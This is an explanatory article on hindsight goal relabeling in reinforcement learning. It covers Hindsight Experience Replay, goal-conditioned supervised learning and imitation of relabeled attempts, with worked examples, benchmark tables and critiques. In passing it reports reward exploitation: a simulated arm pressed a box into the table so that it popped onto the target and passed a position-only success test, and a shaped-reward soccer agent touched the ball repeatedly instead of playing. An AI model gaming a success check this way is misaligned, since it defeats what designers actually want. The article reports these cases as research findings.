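# Hindsight Goal Relabeling: Learning from Attempts That Missed Their Goal

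## What does it mean to relabel an attempt that missed its goal?

Hindsight goal relabeling is a machine learning technique for learning from failed attempts. It takes the record of an attempt that missed its goal, replaces that goal with something the attempt did achieve, and trains the learner on the altered record as a success. Researchers developed it for simulated agents and robots and later applied it to language models.

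*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the idea with a hockey player who is learning to shoot a puck into a net and misses to the right. A standard learning algorithm would learn only that these movements do not score. But the same movements would have scored if the net had been further to the right. A learner that can use this fact gains a good example of how to hit a spot to the right of the net.

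### Terms from reinforcement learning

The technique comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error. The state is the situation at a given moment. For a robot arm, it is the position of the arm's joints and of the objects around it. An action is what the agent does next, and a policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. After each action, the world moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the step. One such step is called a transition. The whole sequence of states and actions from start to finish is called a trajectory, or an attempt.

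The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can over time, with later rewards counting for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's (2024) survey *Reinforcement Learning*, γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, which gives the agent a slight incentive to reach it sooner.

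Many algorithms work by estimating the action-value function, or Q-function. Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. An agent with good estimates only has to pick the action with the highest value. For example, in a corridor of cells with a reward of 1 for entering the last cell and a discount factor γ of 0.9, a step towards the end has a value of 1 from the second-to-last cell, 0.9 from the third-to-last and 0.81 from the fourth-to-last. The values rise towards the goal, so the agent can follow them there.

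But if the value estimates start at zero and the agent never happens to reach the last cell, they stay at zero. This is the problem of sparse reward, where the agent earns a reward only on the rare occasions when it succeeds. The usual remedy is to add rewards for partial progress ("reward shaping"), which takes skill. Andrychowicz and colleagues point to an earlier brick-stacking project that required balancing a formula of five fairly complicated terms. Shaping can also backfire. In Murphy's example, a soccer-playing agent rewarded for touching the ball may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of playing the match, although one mathematical form of shaping provably avoids this. Relabeling addresses the shortage of reward differently, by changing the goal against which an attempt is judged.

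An on-policy algorithm can learn only from actions chosen by the agent's current policy, while an off-policy algorithm can learn from actions from any source, including a human demonstrator. This difference matters for relabeling because the agent chose the actions in a relabeled attempt while pursuing a different goal.

Behavioral cloning uses no rewards. It trains a policy on demonstrations, with each state as the input and the demonstrator's action as the correct output. Murphy notes that the policy learns from the states an expert visited, so it may do much worse in states it reaches through its own errors.

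### Goals, success tests and achieved goals

Relabeling needs a goal-conditioned policy, a rule for choosing actions that takes both the current state and a goal as input. A player who can only aim at one spot can't use the remark about the net. Training the policy on a shot that went right, with "right" as the goal, may help it aim better later at whatever spot someone names.

Andrychowicz and colleagues give every goal g a success test, f_g(s), which equals 1 if state s satisfies the goal and 0 if not. The agent gets a negative reward at every step where the test equals 0. The researchers also assume an achieved-goal map, m(s), which takes any state and returns a goal that the state satisfies, so if g = m(s), then f_g(s) = 1.

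In their small example, the state is a point (x, y) on a plane, and a goal fixes only the x coordinate. The success test for goal g checks whether x = g, and the achieved-goal map is m((x, y)) = x. Suppose the original goal was x = 3 and the attempt ended at (5, 2). The attempt fails the test because its x coordinate is 5. The map returns that 5 as the new goal, and the same final state passes the test for x = 5.

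The relabeled goal leaves out the y coordinate. An attempt that ended at (5, 2) and one that ended at (5, −40) therefore get the same relabeled goal, which is right if the designer cares only about x. If the designer also cared about y but did not put it into the goal, then neither the original success test nor the new label takes y into account. The paper's robot experiments have the same structure. A goal is a position in space for a box or a puck, the test allows a small tolerance, and m(s) returns the object's position.

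Not every goal has such a convenient map. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) describes the map as returning the one goal that a state achieves, and points out that goals like "fold the laundry" do not work this way, because many different states count as folded laundry and one state may satisfy several goals at once. The 2017 definition is somewhat looser than that, since the map only has to return some goal that the state satisfies, and in the x-coordinate example many states already share a goal. But when a state satisfies several goals, somebody still has to choose which one to use as the label, and the definition doesn't specify how.

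### Kaelbling's observation

The reasoning behind relabeling is much older than the hockey example. In *Learning to Achieve Goals*, Kaelbling (1993) presented DG-learning, an algorithm for agents whose goal keeps changing, such as a delivery robot that gets a new destination with every parcel. She stressed how well knowledge carried over from one goal to another.

Kaelbling, in *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, a companion paper, set out the mechanism. DG-learning has no reward function. It keeps a table of estimates DG(s, a, g), the expected number of steps from state s to goal g if the agent starts with action a and acts as well as possible afterwards. When the agent takes action a and lands in a new state s′, the algorithm moves the old estimate part of the way towards

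1 + the smallest DG(s′, a′, g) over all next actions a′,

that is, one step plus the shortest estimated distance from the new state. The calculation uses the state, the action and the new state. Where the agent was trying to go does not enter into it; the goal is "relevant only for bookkeeping purposes", as Kaelbling put it. So the algorithm can make the same correction for every possible goal after every step. If a robot bound for the mail room steps east from a junction and finds itself at the lift, that step is evidence about the way to the lift, and about the way to everything beyond the lift.

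Kaelbling stated that the extra work helps when the agent turns to other goals, but does not speed up learning for the goal it is pursuing at the time. On those other goals, DG-learning needed about a tenth of the data that ordinary Q-learning did.

*Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) restates the point in terms of rewards, crediting Kaelbling. A transition that the agent experienced while pursuing goal g can be reused for any other goal g′, provided the reward function for g′ is known and the reward is recalculated. Andrychowicz and colleagues explain that this works because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses, but not how the world responds to them. Once a puck leaves the stick at a certain angle and speed, the player's intention has no effect on its path. It is easy to keep the goal from affecting the world's response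 in a simulator. This would fail if, say, a bystander heard the robot's instruction and moved things out of its way, because then the goal itself would have changed the outcome.

Kaelbling's table covered all goals, whether or not the attempt reached them. Matthews and colleagues illustrate this with a walk to the supermarket that passes the dentist and a road that leads to the gym. The walk is a successful example of going to the dentist, an unsuccessful but useful example of going to the gym, and a failure as a way to the office. Hindsight relabeling in the narrower sense picks only a goal that the attempt achieved, such as the dentist, so that the learner is sure to see a success. Computing time is a large part of why the narrower version became more common. In a test with 512 goals, Matthews and colleagues found that relabeling every transition with every goal ran 264 times slower than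 their own method, which updates all goals in one pass.

### Reward, imitation or instruction

Suppose a designer asks a robot to put a mug on a shelf, and the robot leaves it on the counter. Relabeling replaces the original goal, the mug on the shelf, with the achieved outcome, the mug on the counter. The effect depends on which part of the training record changes.

In hindsight experience replay, the method of the 2017 paper, relabeling changes the reward. Under the original goal, every step of the mug attempt earned the same negative reward. The algorithm stores the steps again with the counter as the goal and recalculates the rewards, so the penalty stops when the mug reaches the counter. An off-policy algorithm then learns from both versions which actions are worth taking for each goal.

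Goal-conditioned supervised learning, which Ghosh and colleagues introduced, uses no rewards in training. It treats the robot's own attempt as an expert demonstration of putting a mug on the counter, and trains the policy by behavioral cloning to repeat those actions when the counter is the goal. This is simpler than recalculating rewards, but it relies more on the assumption that the robot's movements are worth copying. With recalculated rewards, the algorithm has to work out which movements helped, whereas imitation copies all of them, including the mistakes.

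The remaining possibility is to rewrite the instruction, so that "put the mug on the shelf" becomes "put the mug on the counter". *HIGhER* (Cideron, Seurin and colleagues, 2019) did this early on for agents that follow written instructions in a simulated world. When the agent failed, a generator trained on past successes wrote a new instruction to match what the agent had done. *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to text. It treats the instruction as the goal and the language model as a goal-conditioned policy whose actions are the words or word fragments it produces. If the output does not fit the instruction, the method replaces the instruction with one that the output does fit.

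Researchers train on attempts with rewritten instructions in different ways. Cideron and colleagues attach a positive reward to the relabeled attempt, while Zhang and colleagues use ordinary supervised learning, which is a form of imitation. This form of relabeling differs from the others because a person, a program or another model (the relabeler) has to write the new instruction and can get it wrong, whereas a position can be read directly from the state. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, make this difficulty central to their work on robots that act on camera images and spoken-style commands. In one of their examples, the command is to put a green container in a bowl, and the robot puts a roll of tape there instead. The recording doesn't come with the correct description, "put the tape in the bowl", so a second model has to watch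 the video and infer it.

### A true label and a wanted lesson

The failed attempt does show how to get a mug onto the counter, but that may not be what the designer wanted to teach.

A reasonable initial argument for relabeling is that the policy takes the goal as an input, so an example with the label "counter" does not teach the robot to use the counter when someone asks for the shelf. It may well teach the robot to grip and carry a mug, which the shelf task also requires. Even a label that contradicts the command can be useful. When Xu and colleagues trained a robot policy to close a microwave, some failed attempts received the label "Pull the microwave door open", yet the trained policy still closed it more than half the time.

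The doubt is about what the label leaves out. In *Rewriting History with Inverse RL*, Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues (2020) describe relabeling as supposing that past behavior was optimal for some task and asking "for what task was it optimal?" They find that the final state is exactly the right answer when the reward function gives an infinite penalty for ending anywhere but the goal and no penalty for anything that happens before the last step. They add that this is "rarely the metric of success that we actually care about". Under this reward function, a robot that sweeps two glasses to the floor on its way to the counter has given a perfect demonstration if the goal specifies only the mug's position.

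## How does hindsight experience replay learn from failures?

Hindsight experience replay (HER) is the form of relabeling that recalculates rewards. It relabels transitions after an attempt, so it does not change how the agent behaves during the attempt. The relabeling happens in the replay buffer, a large store of past transitions from which an off-policy algorithm learns in random batches. Replay buffers were already common in 2017, when Andrychowicz and colleagues added a second set of entries with the same transitions but different goals.

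### The algorithm

One round of training has four steps:

1. The algorithm picks a starting state and an original goal g, and the agent acts for a fixed number of steps with g as an input to its policy. Some of the actions are random, so that the agent tries new things.
2. The algorithm stores every transition in the buffer together with g and a reward. The reward is 0 if the new state passes the success test for g and −1 if it does not.
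3. For every transition, the algorithm chooses one or more relabeled goals g′. In the simplest version there is just one, the goal achieved in the final state of the attempt. The algorithm recalculates the reward for g′ and stores a copy of the transition with the new goal and the new reward. The state, the action and the new state stay as they were.
4. The algorithm draws random batches from the buffer, which contain both original and relabeled transitions, and uses them to improve its value estimates.

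For the last step the researchers relied on existing algorithms. One was the Deep Q-Network (DQN), which trains a neural network to estimate Q(s, a, g), the value of action a in state s when the goal is g. After a transition from s to s′ with reward r, it moves the estimate towards

r + γ × the largest Q(s′, a′, g) over all next actions a′.

This is essentially Kaelbling's 1993 update with the sign reversed, apart from the discount factor γ. A penalty of 1 per step replaces her count of steps, and a network that can generalize to new goals replaces her table. DQN needs a finite list of actions to compare. A robot arm can move in infinitely many ways, so the researchers used Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients (DDPG) for it, in which a second network learns to produce the action that the Q-function rates highest.

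### A four-bit example

Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced the method with a toy task. The state is a row of n bits, and each action flips one of them. The goal is to reach a particular row, and an attempt lasts n steps.

In a four-bit example, the agent starts at 0000 and its original goal is 1110. It flips the first bit, then the fourth, then the second, then the fourth again, and ends at 1100, which differs from the goal by one bit. The table shows each step's score, based on the state the step leads to.

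| Step | Bit flipped | New state | Reward for original goal 1110 | Reward for relabeled goal 1100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | 1000 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | fourth | 1001 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | second | 1101 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | fourth | 1100 | −1 | 0 |

Only the last reward changes, but the algorithm now has a success to work backwards from. Suppose an attempt ends when it reaches its goal, and γ is 0.98, as in the paper. For the goal 1100, step 4 is worth 0. Step 3 is worth −1 + 0.98 × 0 = −1, step 2 is worth −1 + 0.98 × (−1) = −1.98, and step 1 is worth −2.94. The record contains no success for the original goal, so the estimates for these steps fall towards −50, the value of failing forever.

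In the recorded path, the agent takes a detour by turning the fourth bit on and then off again. HER can learn to skip this detour. If the agent flips the second bit at 1000 in some other attempt and reaches 1100, that action gets a value of 0 for the goal 1100, which is higher than the −1.98 for flipping the fourth bit. The update always uses the best next action, so the value of step 1 rises from −2.94 to −1. The policy learns the two-step route even if the agent never took it in a single attempt.

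Plain DQN solved the task only up to 13 bits, which have 8,192 possible states. With HER, it solved the task up to 50 bits, which have about a million billion states. The agent can have visited only a tiny fraction of those, so the network must have generalized from the relabeled goals to new ones. The toy task makes this fairly easy, because the same rule of flipping any bit that differs from the goal works for every goal. The researchers also argue that the usual remedy of rewarding the agent for visiting unfamiliar states would not help here, because the agent already visits many different states and there are too many to cover.

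*Hindsight policy gradients* (2017), which presents a related method, separately compares DQN with and without HER at 8 and 16 bits. DQN with HER learned in both cases. Plain DQN learned nothing, even at 8 bits, which is well below the 13-bit limit found in the earlier experiment. That limit therefore seems to depend on the details of training, but HER improved on plain DQN in both experiments.

### Three tasks for a robot arm

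The main experiments used a simulated Fetch arm, a robot with seven degrees of freedom and a two-fingered gripper. Each attempt lasted 50 steps. At each step the policy chose how to move the gripper and how far apart to hold its fingers. There were three tasks:

- In pushing, the arm had to move a box to a target on the table with its fingers locked, so that it could not grasp.
- In sliding, it had to hit a puck so that the puck came to rest at a target beyond the arm's reach.
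- In pick-and-place, it had to lift a box to a target in the air.

Rewards were binary, as in the toy task. The reported success rates count an attempt as successful if the object ended within 7 cm of the target in pushing and pick-and-place, or within 20 cm in sliding. These margins are generous, since the objects were 5 cm wide and a circle of radius 20 cm covers about a third of the square in which the sliding targets lay.

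Even so, DDPG without HER could not solve any of the tasks in five runs with different random seeds. Adding a bonus for rarely visited states produced some progress on sliding but none on the other two tasks. DDPG with HER solved all three almost perfectly, though it did so on sliding only with the best method of choosing relabeled goals. Training on eight processor cores took about two and a half hours for pushing and pick-and-place, and six for sliding.

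The researchers could not train any policy for pick-and-place until they recorded one state in which the gripper already held the box and started half of the training attempts from it. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) reports a retest of the three tasks without this head start, in which HER failed every time on one of them, apparently pick-and-place. In *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2018) did without the head start by putting some of the targets on the table and some in the air.

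Relabeling can only use outcomes that occur. If the arm never touches the box, the achieved goal is the box's starting position and every relabeled reward is 0 whatever the arm did, so the agent learns almost nothing from the attempt. Once the arm bumps the box by accident, the relabeled rewards begin to depend on the arm's actions. But if the box has only slid along the table, the agent has no examples of it in the air, and random movements rarely produce a grasp.

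When training goes well, the relabeled goals automatically get harder. An unskilled agent achieves easy goals, learns from them, and then achieves somewhat harder ones. Andrychowicz and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum.

### Which goals to replay

In step 3 of the algorithm, somebody has to decide where the relabeled goals come from. The 2017 paper compares four strategies:

- "Final" uses the goal achieved at the end of the attempt.
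- "Future" uses k goals achieved at random moments later in the same attempt, after the transition in question.
- "Episode" uses k goals achieved at random moments anywhere in the same attempt.
- "Random" uses k goals achieved at any time in training so far.

In the four-bit example, step 3 leads from 1001 to 1101. "Final" gives this step the goal 1100 and a reward of −1. "Future" picks either 1101, for a reward of 0, or 1100. "Episode" may also pick 1000, which the agent had already left. "Random" may pick something like 0011, which this attempt never reached, so the copy may be no more informative than the original failure.

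The "random" strategy did worst. The other three solved pushing and pick-and-place almost perfectly for every k, but only "future" did so on sliding, and it worked best with k at 4 or 8. The researchers concluded that the most valuable goals are those the agent is about to achieve. That is plausible, but the comparison did not separate goals by how soon the agent reached them. Using goals that were only close to these outcomes brought no further gain.

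Performance fell when k, the number of relabeled copies for each original transition, went above 8. The original transitions make up 1/(k + 1) of the buffer, which is 20% for k = 4, 11% for k = 8 and 6% for k = 16. The researchers attribute the decline to this shrinking share. The original goals are the ones the agent has to reach when it is tested.

### One goal, and shaped rewards

HER can also help an agent that needs to reach only one goal. When Andrychowicz and colleagues repeated the experiments with the same target in every attempt, DDPG with HER still did much better than DDPG alone. It learned more slowly than with varied targets, so they advise training on many goals even when only one matters.

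They also tried replacing the binary reward with a shaped one, based either on the object's distance from the target or on how much each step reduced that distance. Neither DDPG nor DDPG with HER could solve any of the tasks with these rewards. The paper gives two possible reasons. The agent may have been maximizing something quite different from the success test, which only checks whether the object ends up near the target. A distance-based reward may also discourage experimentation, because it punishes the agent for moving the box the wrong way. In some runs the agent learned not to touch the box at all.

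Plappert and colleagues later confirmed only part of this 2017 result. On their slightly revised tasks, HER did best with binary rewards but could also learn from distance-based ones. DDPG without HER usually did better with distance-based rewards. The researchers suggest that binary rewards suit HER because the Q-function then only has to distinguish success from failure, and because a distance-based reward encourages the agent to move straight toward the target. A robot hand that has to rotate a block, for example, may do better by getting a proper grip first.

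### From the simulator to a physical robot

The researchers then tested a pick-and-place policy on a real Fetch arm. The policy, trained in simulation with the "future" strategy and k = 4, succeeded in 2 of 5 trials. In training it had always received the exact position of the box, but on the real robot a separate network estimated the position from a camera image, with small errors. After the researchers retrained the policy with random noise (standard deviation 1 cm) added to its observations, it succeeded in 5 of 5 trials.

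Five trials is very few, and the test was also easier than it sounds. The camera estimate was used only to set up a simulated copy of the scene at the start of each attempt. The policy then ran in the simulator, and the real arm copied the simulated arm's joint angles. If the box had slipped in the real gripper, the policy would have received no information about it. The trials do show that the learned movements were physically workable, which was not certain for a policy trained entirely in simulation.

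### What HER takes for granted

Relabeling is legitimate in these experiments because several conditions hold.

The algorithm must know the test for success so that it can recalculate the reward for a goal that nobody set at the time. Plappert and colleagues built this into the standard software for their tasks, which lets the learning algorithm compute the reward for any combination of achieved and desired goals. If the test is flawed, however, the recalculated rewards will be too. In the pushing task, the agent at one point learned to press the box into the table, which the simulator's soft contacts allowed, so that the contact forces squeezed it out onto the target. This counted as a success because the test checked only the box's position. Andrychowicz and colleagues added a penalty for objects that sink into each other. The penalty does not depend on the goal, so it still applies when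 the goal changes.

**A known achieved-goal map.** In the arm tasks, the achieved goal is the object's position, but it can be defined in other ways. *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL* (2025) describes three variants of HER that differ only in how they define the relabeled goal. One uses the whole state, and the other two build goals from logical facts about the state.

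Hindsight experience replay (HER) requires dynamics that do not depend on the goal, so that a recorded transition could equally have happened under the relabeled goal. This may still hold when an action's result is partly random, but HER can then credit the action for a lucky result. Plappert and colleagues raised this problem in theory but had not noticed it in practice.

Plappert and colleagues point out that relabeled data are unusually off-policy, meaning far from what the current policy would do. Ordinary replay data come from a slightly older version of the same policy, while relabeled data contain a goal that the policy never received. HER therefore needs a correction if it is to add up the rewards of several recorded steps, as some algorithms do to speed up learning. In every version that the 2017 paper tests, HER keeps the original transitions alongside the relabeled ones.

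### HER in current methods

HER is still widely used years after the 2017 experiments. In 2026, Matthews and colleagues called it the "ubiquitous" method for relabeling goals. Newer methods often include it as one component.

Lei, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *GCHR* that relabeling alone leaves much of the experience unused. Their method, goal-conditioned hindsight regularization, runs HER with soft actor-critic (SAC), a more recent off-policy algorithm, and adds two influences on the policy. The first is imitation, which nudges the policy for a relabeled goal towards the action the agent actually took. For the second, the method collects the goals that an attempt passed through, works out what a slightly older copy of the policy would do to reach each of them, and pulls the policy for the original goal towards a mixture of those actions, since an achieved goal may be a stepping stone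 to the one the agent missed. When the researchers tested the two influences separately, the second mattered more.

They compared the methods on versions of the Fetch tasks and on a simulated robot hand that has to bring its fingertips to given positions. The numbers are success rates in percent, from five random seeds.

| Method | Arm: reach | Arm: pick-and-place | Arm: push | Hand: reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
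| DDPG | 100.0 | 3.8 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| SAC | 99.8 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 0.0 |
| DDPG with HER | 100.0 | 15.3 | 10.2 | 23.4 |
| SAC with HER | 100.0 | 10.8 | 9.4 | 17.6 |
| GCHR | 100.0 | 35.4 | 60.5 | 75.5 |

The large gains in the table probably reflect faster learning rather than better final performance. The same paper reports a 99.5% success rate for GCHR on pushing "after training", compared with 60.5% in the table, and does not state when the researchers measured the lower figure. DDPG with HER had solved a similar pushing task almost perfectly in 2017, so the table's 10.2% is very unlikely to be the best it can do. The paper also includes a more modest comparison, in which GCHR needed about 4,000 training samples to reach a 45% success rate on pushing and DDPG with HER needed more than 6,000.

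The theory behind GCHR also makes a stronger assumption than any in HER, that all states satisfying the same goal are nearly equivalent starting points for reaching other goals. Lei and colleagues argue that this is natural for a robot that can turn around on the spot. It is less natural for sliding a puck, because a puck at rest and a puck passing through the same point at speed satisfy the same goal but will end up in different places.

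Matthews and colleagues tested HER in a setting that fits its assumptions poorly, because one state can satisfy many goals at once. They defined 512 goals in the survival game Craftax, such as collecting one piece of wood or standing next to the final boss. HER improved their base algorithm only marginally, and updating all the goals together worked much better. But HER beat the basic form of this all-goals method in a simpler version of the game with 136 goals, and the two did about equally well in the larger of two mazes for a simulated four-legged robot.

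The tasks have become harder as well. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) points out that the Fetch tasks mostly consist of a single short action, such as one pick-and-place, and take around 50 steps at most. Its own benchmark includes tasks that take up to about 3,000 steps. It is also offline, so the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't make new attempts. Training methods for this setting commonly use HER's central idea of treating a later state in a recording as the goal for an earlier one. In the 2024 results for moving cubes, when the learner received the exact state of the scene, the best of six methods succeeded 68% of the time with one cube, 40% with two, 4% with three and 0% with four. When it received camera images instead, the best results were 89%, 39%, 21% and 14%. In this setting, a learner often has to combine pieces of different recordings into a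 sequence that none of them contains, and a relabeled goal from a single recording doesn't show how to do that.

OGBench also uses the whole state as the goal, so nobody has to decide which parts matter. But if a recording ends with a cube in the right place, the relabeled goal includes the arm's posture, the gripper's state and every velocity as well as the cube's position. A later attempt that puts the cube in exactly the same place with the arm held differently therefore counts as a failure in training.

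Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026), in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, address this by adding a list of ones and zeros to the goal to mark the variables that count. The success test averages the squared differences between state and goal over only the marked variables. During training, the method pairs relabeled states with many different lists, so a user can later give the same policy a goal for the cube's position, the gripper's position or both. On cube and household-scene tasks, averaged over five learning algorithms, the success rate was 24.5% with whole states as goals, 55.0% with the marked variables and 60.6% when the researchers fixed the relevant variables in advance. In simple mazes, where the state contains little besides the position, all three versions had success rates between 47% and 48%.

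The direction of this result makes sense, but the size of the gap is uncertain. One of the five algorithms, GCIQL, succeeded with two cubes 2% of the time using whole-state goals in this study, against 40% in Park and colleagues' original results for the task of the same name. A stronger baseline would have left less room for improvement. Scores on OGBench seem to depend heavily on the set-up. An algorithm called QRL solved the large point maze at least 84% of the time in Park and colleagues' tests, but only 7% of the time in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026), where the best of thirteen methods reached 71%. The marked-variable method also lowered some success rates, such as GCIQL's in a medium-sized maze for the four-legged robot, which fell from 61% to 30%.

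## Can relabeled failures simply be imitated?

HER still has to learn a value function, which is the fragile part of the method. Each value estimate depends on others, so errors can compound, and the results are sensitive to the training settings. Ghosh and colleagues' goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL) avoids learning a value function by imitating the agent's own relabeled attempts.

### The GCSL loop

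GCSL repeats four steps:

1. The algorithm draws a goal g from the range of goals the designer cares about, and the agent pursues it for T steps with its current policy.
2. The algorithm stores the attempt, whether or not it reached g.
3. It turns the attempt into training examples of the form (s_t, a_t, s_{t+h}, h), one for every time t and every later time t + h. The inputs are the state s_t, the relabeled goal s_{t+h} and the horizon h, which is the number of steps left. The correct output is the recorded action a_t.
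4. It trains the policy π(a | s, g, h) on the examples from all attempts so far, by raising the probability of the recorded actions.

The original goal affects which actions the agent takes in step 1, but it is not included in the examples. A 50-step attempt, the length used in the paper's experiments, yields 1,225 examples. They all stay valid however much the policy changes later, because an attempt that ended at the counter is still a way to get to the counter.

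In practice, the algorithm samples these examples by picking a random moment in an attempt and then a random later state as the goal. Jurgenson and Tamar (2023), in *Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning with Sub-Goal Prediction*, proved that this favors nearby goals, since a late starting moment leaves only nearby states to choose from. In an attempt of 50 steps, about 9% of the draws have a goal one step away and only 0.04% have a goal 49 steps away, so the policy gets little practice with distant goals. They added a second model that predicts a state halfway to the goal, and the policy aims for that state instead. In a test with ready-made demonstrations, this raised the accuracy of the predicted actions from 74% to 77% in a grid of large rooms. It lowered accuracy from 85% to 63% in a maze of two intertwined spirals, where a small error can put the halfway state in the wrong corridor.

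### Being there at the end

GCSL's premise is that an attempt is optimal for the state it ended in, but whether that is true depends on how success is measured. Ghosh and colleagues define a policy's performance, J(π), as the probability that the agent is at the goal at the last step, averaged over goals. By this measure, an attempt that ended at the counter has a perfect score for the counter, and no other route could have done better, leaving aside luck under random dynamics. Under HER's penalty of 1 per step, the premise fails because a direct route scores higher than a detour.

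Suppose a robot wanders along a corridor and passes through cells 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, in that order. It took six steps to get to a cell that is two steps away. GCSL extracts four examples that start in cell 1 and have cell 2 as the goal:

| Time in cell 1 | Recorded action | Steps left (h) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 1 |
| 1 | right | 5 |
| 3 | left | 3 |
| 5 | right | 1 |

By GCSL's measure, the step to the left isn't a mistake, because with three steps remaining, a robot that moves back to cell 0 can still be in cell 2 at the end. A policy that receives h as an input can learn this and still go straight to cell 2 when h is 1. Without h, the four examples have the same input, and the policy moves away from its goal a quarter of the time.

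Ghosh and colleagues left out h in their main experiments because including it sped up learning on some tasks but made exploration worse on others. They acknowledge that GCSL could in theory learn roundabout routes, but the routes they observed were fairly direct. This is possibly in part because, after an initial random phase, the agent collects data by always taking the most probable action, which in the corridor would be the step to the right.

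They also defend the measure itself because it favors reliable routes over fast ones. An agent that only has to be at the goal by the end has no reason to take a risky shortcut. This suits a robot with a fixed amount of time per task better than one that should finish early and move on.

### Two theorems

Ghosh and colleagues proved two results about GCSL. The first is a lower bound on performance. For simplicity, it assumes that a single policy, π_old, collected all the data and that the algorithm relabels only with the final state:

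J(π) ≥ J_GCSL(π) − 4T(T − 1)α² + C

GCSL maximizes J_GCSL(π), the log-probability that the new policy π gives to the recorded actions, summed over each attempt and averaged over attempts. The constant C does not depend on π. α is the largest total variation distance between π and π_old at any state, goal and horizon. A distance of 0 means the two policies give identical action probabilities, and 1 means they have no actions in common.

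The penalty for moving away from π_old grows quickly with the length of the attempt. For T = 50, it is 9,800α², so a distance of 0.01 gives a penalty of 0.98, while J cannot exceed 1. Relabeling makes the bound even looser. Ghosh and colleagues show that this extra looseness disappears if every attempt reaches its original goal, or if the attempts that miss look the same as the ones that succeed. Neither is likely early in training, when relabeling is most useful.

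The second theorem is stronger but has stricter conditions. The dynamics must be deterministic, meaning the same action in the same state always has the same result, and π_old must give every action a nonzero probability in every situation. Under these conditions, the policy that maximizes J_GCSL also maximizes J. If a learned policy stays within a total variation distance of ε from that policy everywhere, its performance falls short of the best possible by less than εT.

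This holds because, with deterministic dynamics, every action that GCSL imitates for a goal led to a state from which the agent could still reach that goal in the remaining time. In that state the policy again imitates only such actions, until the agent reaches the goal. Errors add up, however, so with T = 50 and ε = 0.01 the theorem allows a shortfall of up to 0.5. The argument also depends on h, which the policy in the main experiments did not receive.

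### How GCSL performs

Ghosh and colleagues tested GCSL on five simulated tasks: moving through four connected rooms, pushing a block with a robot arm, landing a spacecraft in the game Lunar Lander, opening a cabinet door to a given angle, and turning a valve with a nine-jointed claw. They compared it with TD3-HER, which combines HER with an improved version of DDPG, and with PPO, a popular on-policy algorithm that does not relabel. They measured the distance to the goal at the last step, over five random seeds. GCSL did much better than both algorithms on the block and valve tasks, slightly better on Lunar Lander, and slightly worse than PPO on the door.

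Other tests support the claim that GCSL is easy to use. Its results varied less than those of TD3-HER across nine combinations of network size and training frequency. When the researchers added 200 expert demonstrations of the pushing task, GCSL kept improving on them, while TD3-HER barely got beyond the policy it had first cloned from them. GCSL learned much more slowly from purely random actions than from new attempts by the improving policy. It also did worse when relabeling used only goals up to three steps away.

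A later comparison on the same five tasks gave different results. Zhang and Stadie (2022), in *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective*, paired HER with Q-learning over a finite list of actions. To keep the comparison fair, they withheld the designer's success test from HER and rewarded it only when the relabeled goal was the next state. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over five seeds.

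| Method | Rooms | Lunar Lander | Pushing | Door | Valve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCSL | 78.3 | 50.0 | 44.7 | 19.1 | 16.8 |
| HER | 86.4 | 50.8 | 54.6 | 83.8 | 20.2 |
| HER, also imitating every action | 82.9 | 35.3 | 52.6 | 76.4 | 16.9 |
| HER, also imitating selected actions | 96.3 | 57.6 | 66.0 | 88.6 | 27.9 |

Except on the door task, the differences between GCSL and HER are not much larger than the variation between runs. Even so, these results don't fit well with the earlier finding that GCSL clearly beats HER. Ghosh and colleagues had themselves noticed that TD3-HER matched GCSL on the door task once it also chose from a finite list of actions. The ranking seems to depend a good deal on how well the value-based method is implemented.

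The last two rows of the table are more informative. Zhang and Stadie describe relabeling as matching two probability distributions. One is the distribution of states, actions and later states in the recordings. In the other, the recorded states and a set of goals are given, and the policy chooses the actions. GCSL minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. But a recorded action is certain to be a good choice only for reaching the next state, and it may have been a detour for a goal twenty steps later.

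This would explain why adding imitation of every action to HER made the results worse on all five tasks. Zhang and Stadie's method imitates an action only if, according to the learned Q-function, it brought the agent closer to the goal by some minimum number of steps. The method had the highest success rate on every task, but it needs a value function, which GCSL was meant to avoid.

### What imitation computes

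*Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha et al., 2022) showed that imitating relabeled attempts can also make a policy worse, even with unlimited data and a perfect learner. The analysis covers a family of methods that the paper calls outcome-conditioned behavioral cloning (OCBC). These methods label each attempt with an outcome it produced, then train the policy to imitate the attempt when given that outcome. The outcome may be a state, as in GCSL, an amount of reward, or a description in words.

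Suppose the agent has made many attempts at many tasks, and let β(a | s) be the share of visits to state s in which it took action a, whatever task it was working on. A perfect learner that imitates the attempts labeled with outcome e will take action a as often as the agent took it in state s when e came afterwards. By Bayes' rule, this is

π(a | s, e) = P(e follows | s, a) × β(a | s) / P(e follows | s).

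The denominator is the same for every action, so it only scales the probabilities to add up to 1. The first factor is the chance of getting outcome e after action a if the agent then carries on with its average behavior. That is a Q-function, for a reward that the agent earns by producing e. (In the paper's version, outcomes further in the future count for less.) So the result of imitation is

π(a | s, e) ∝ Q(s, a, e) × β(a | s),

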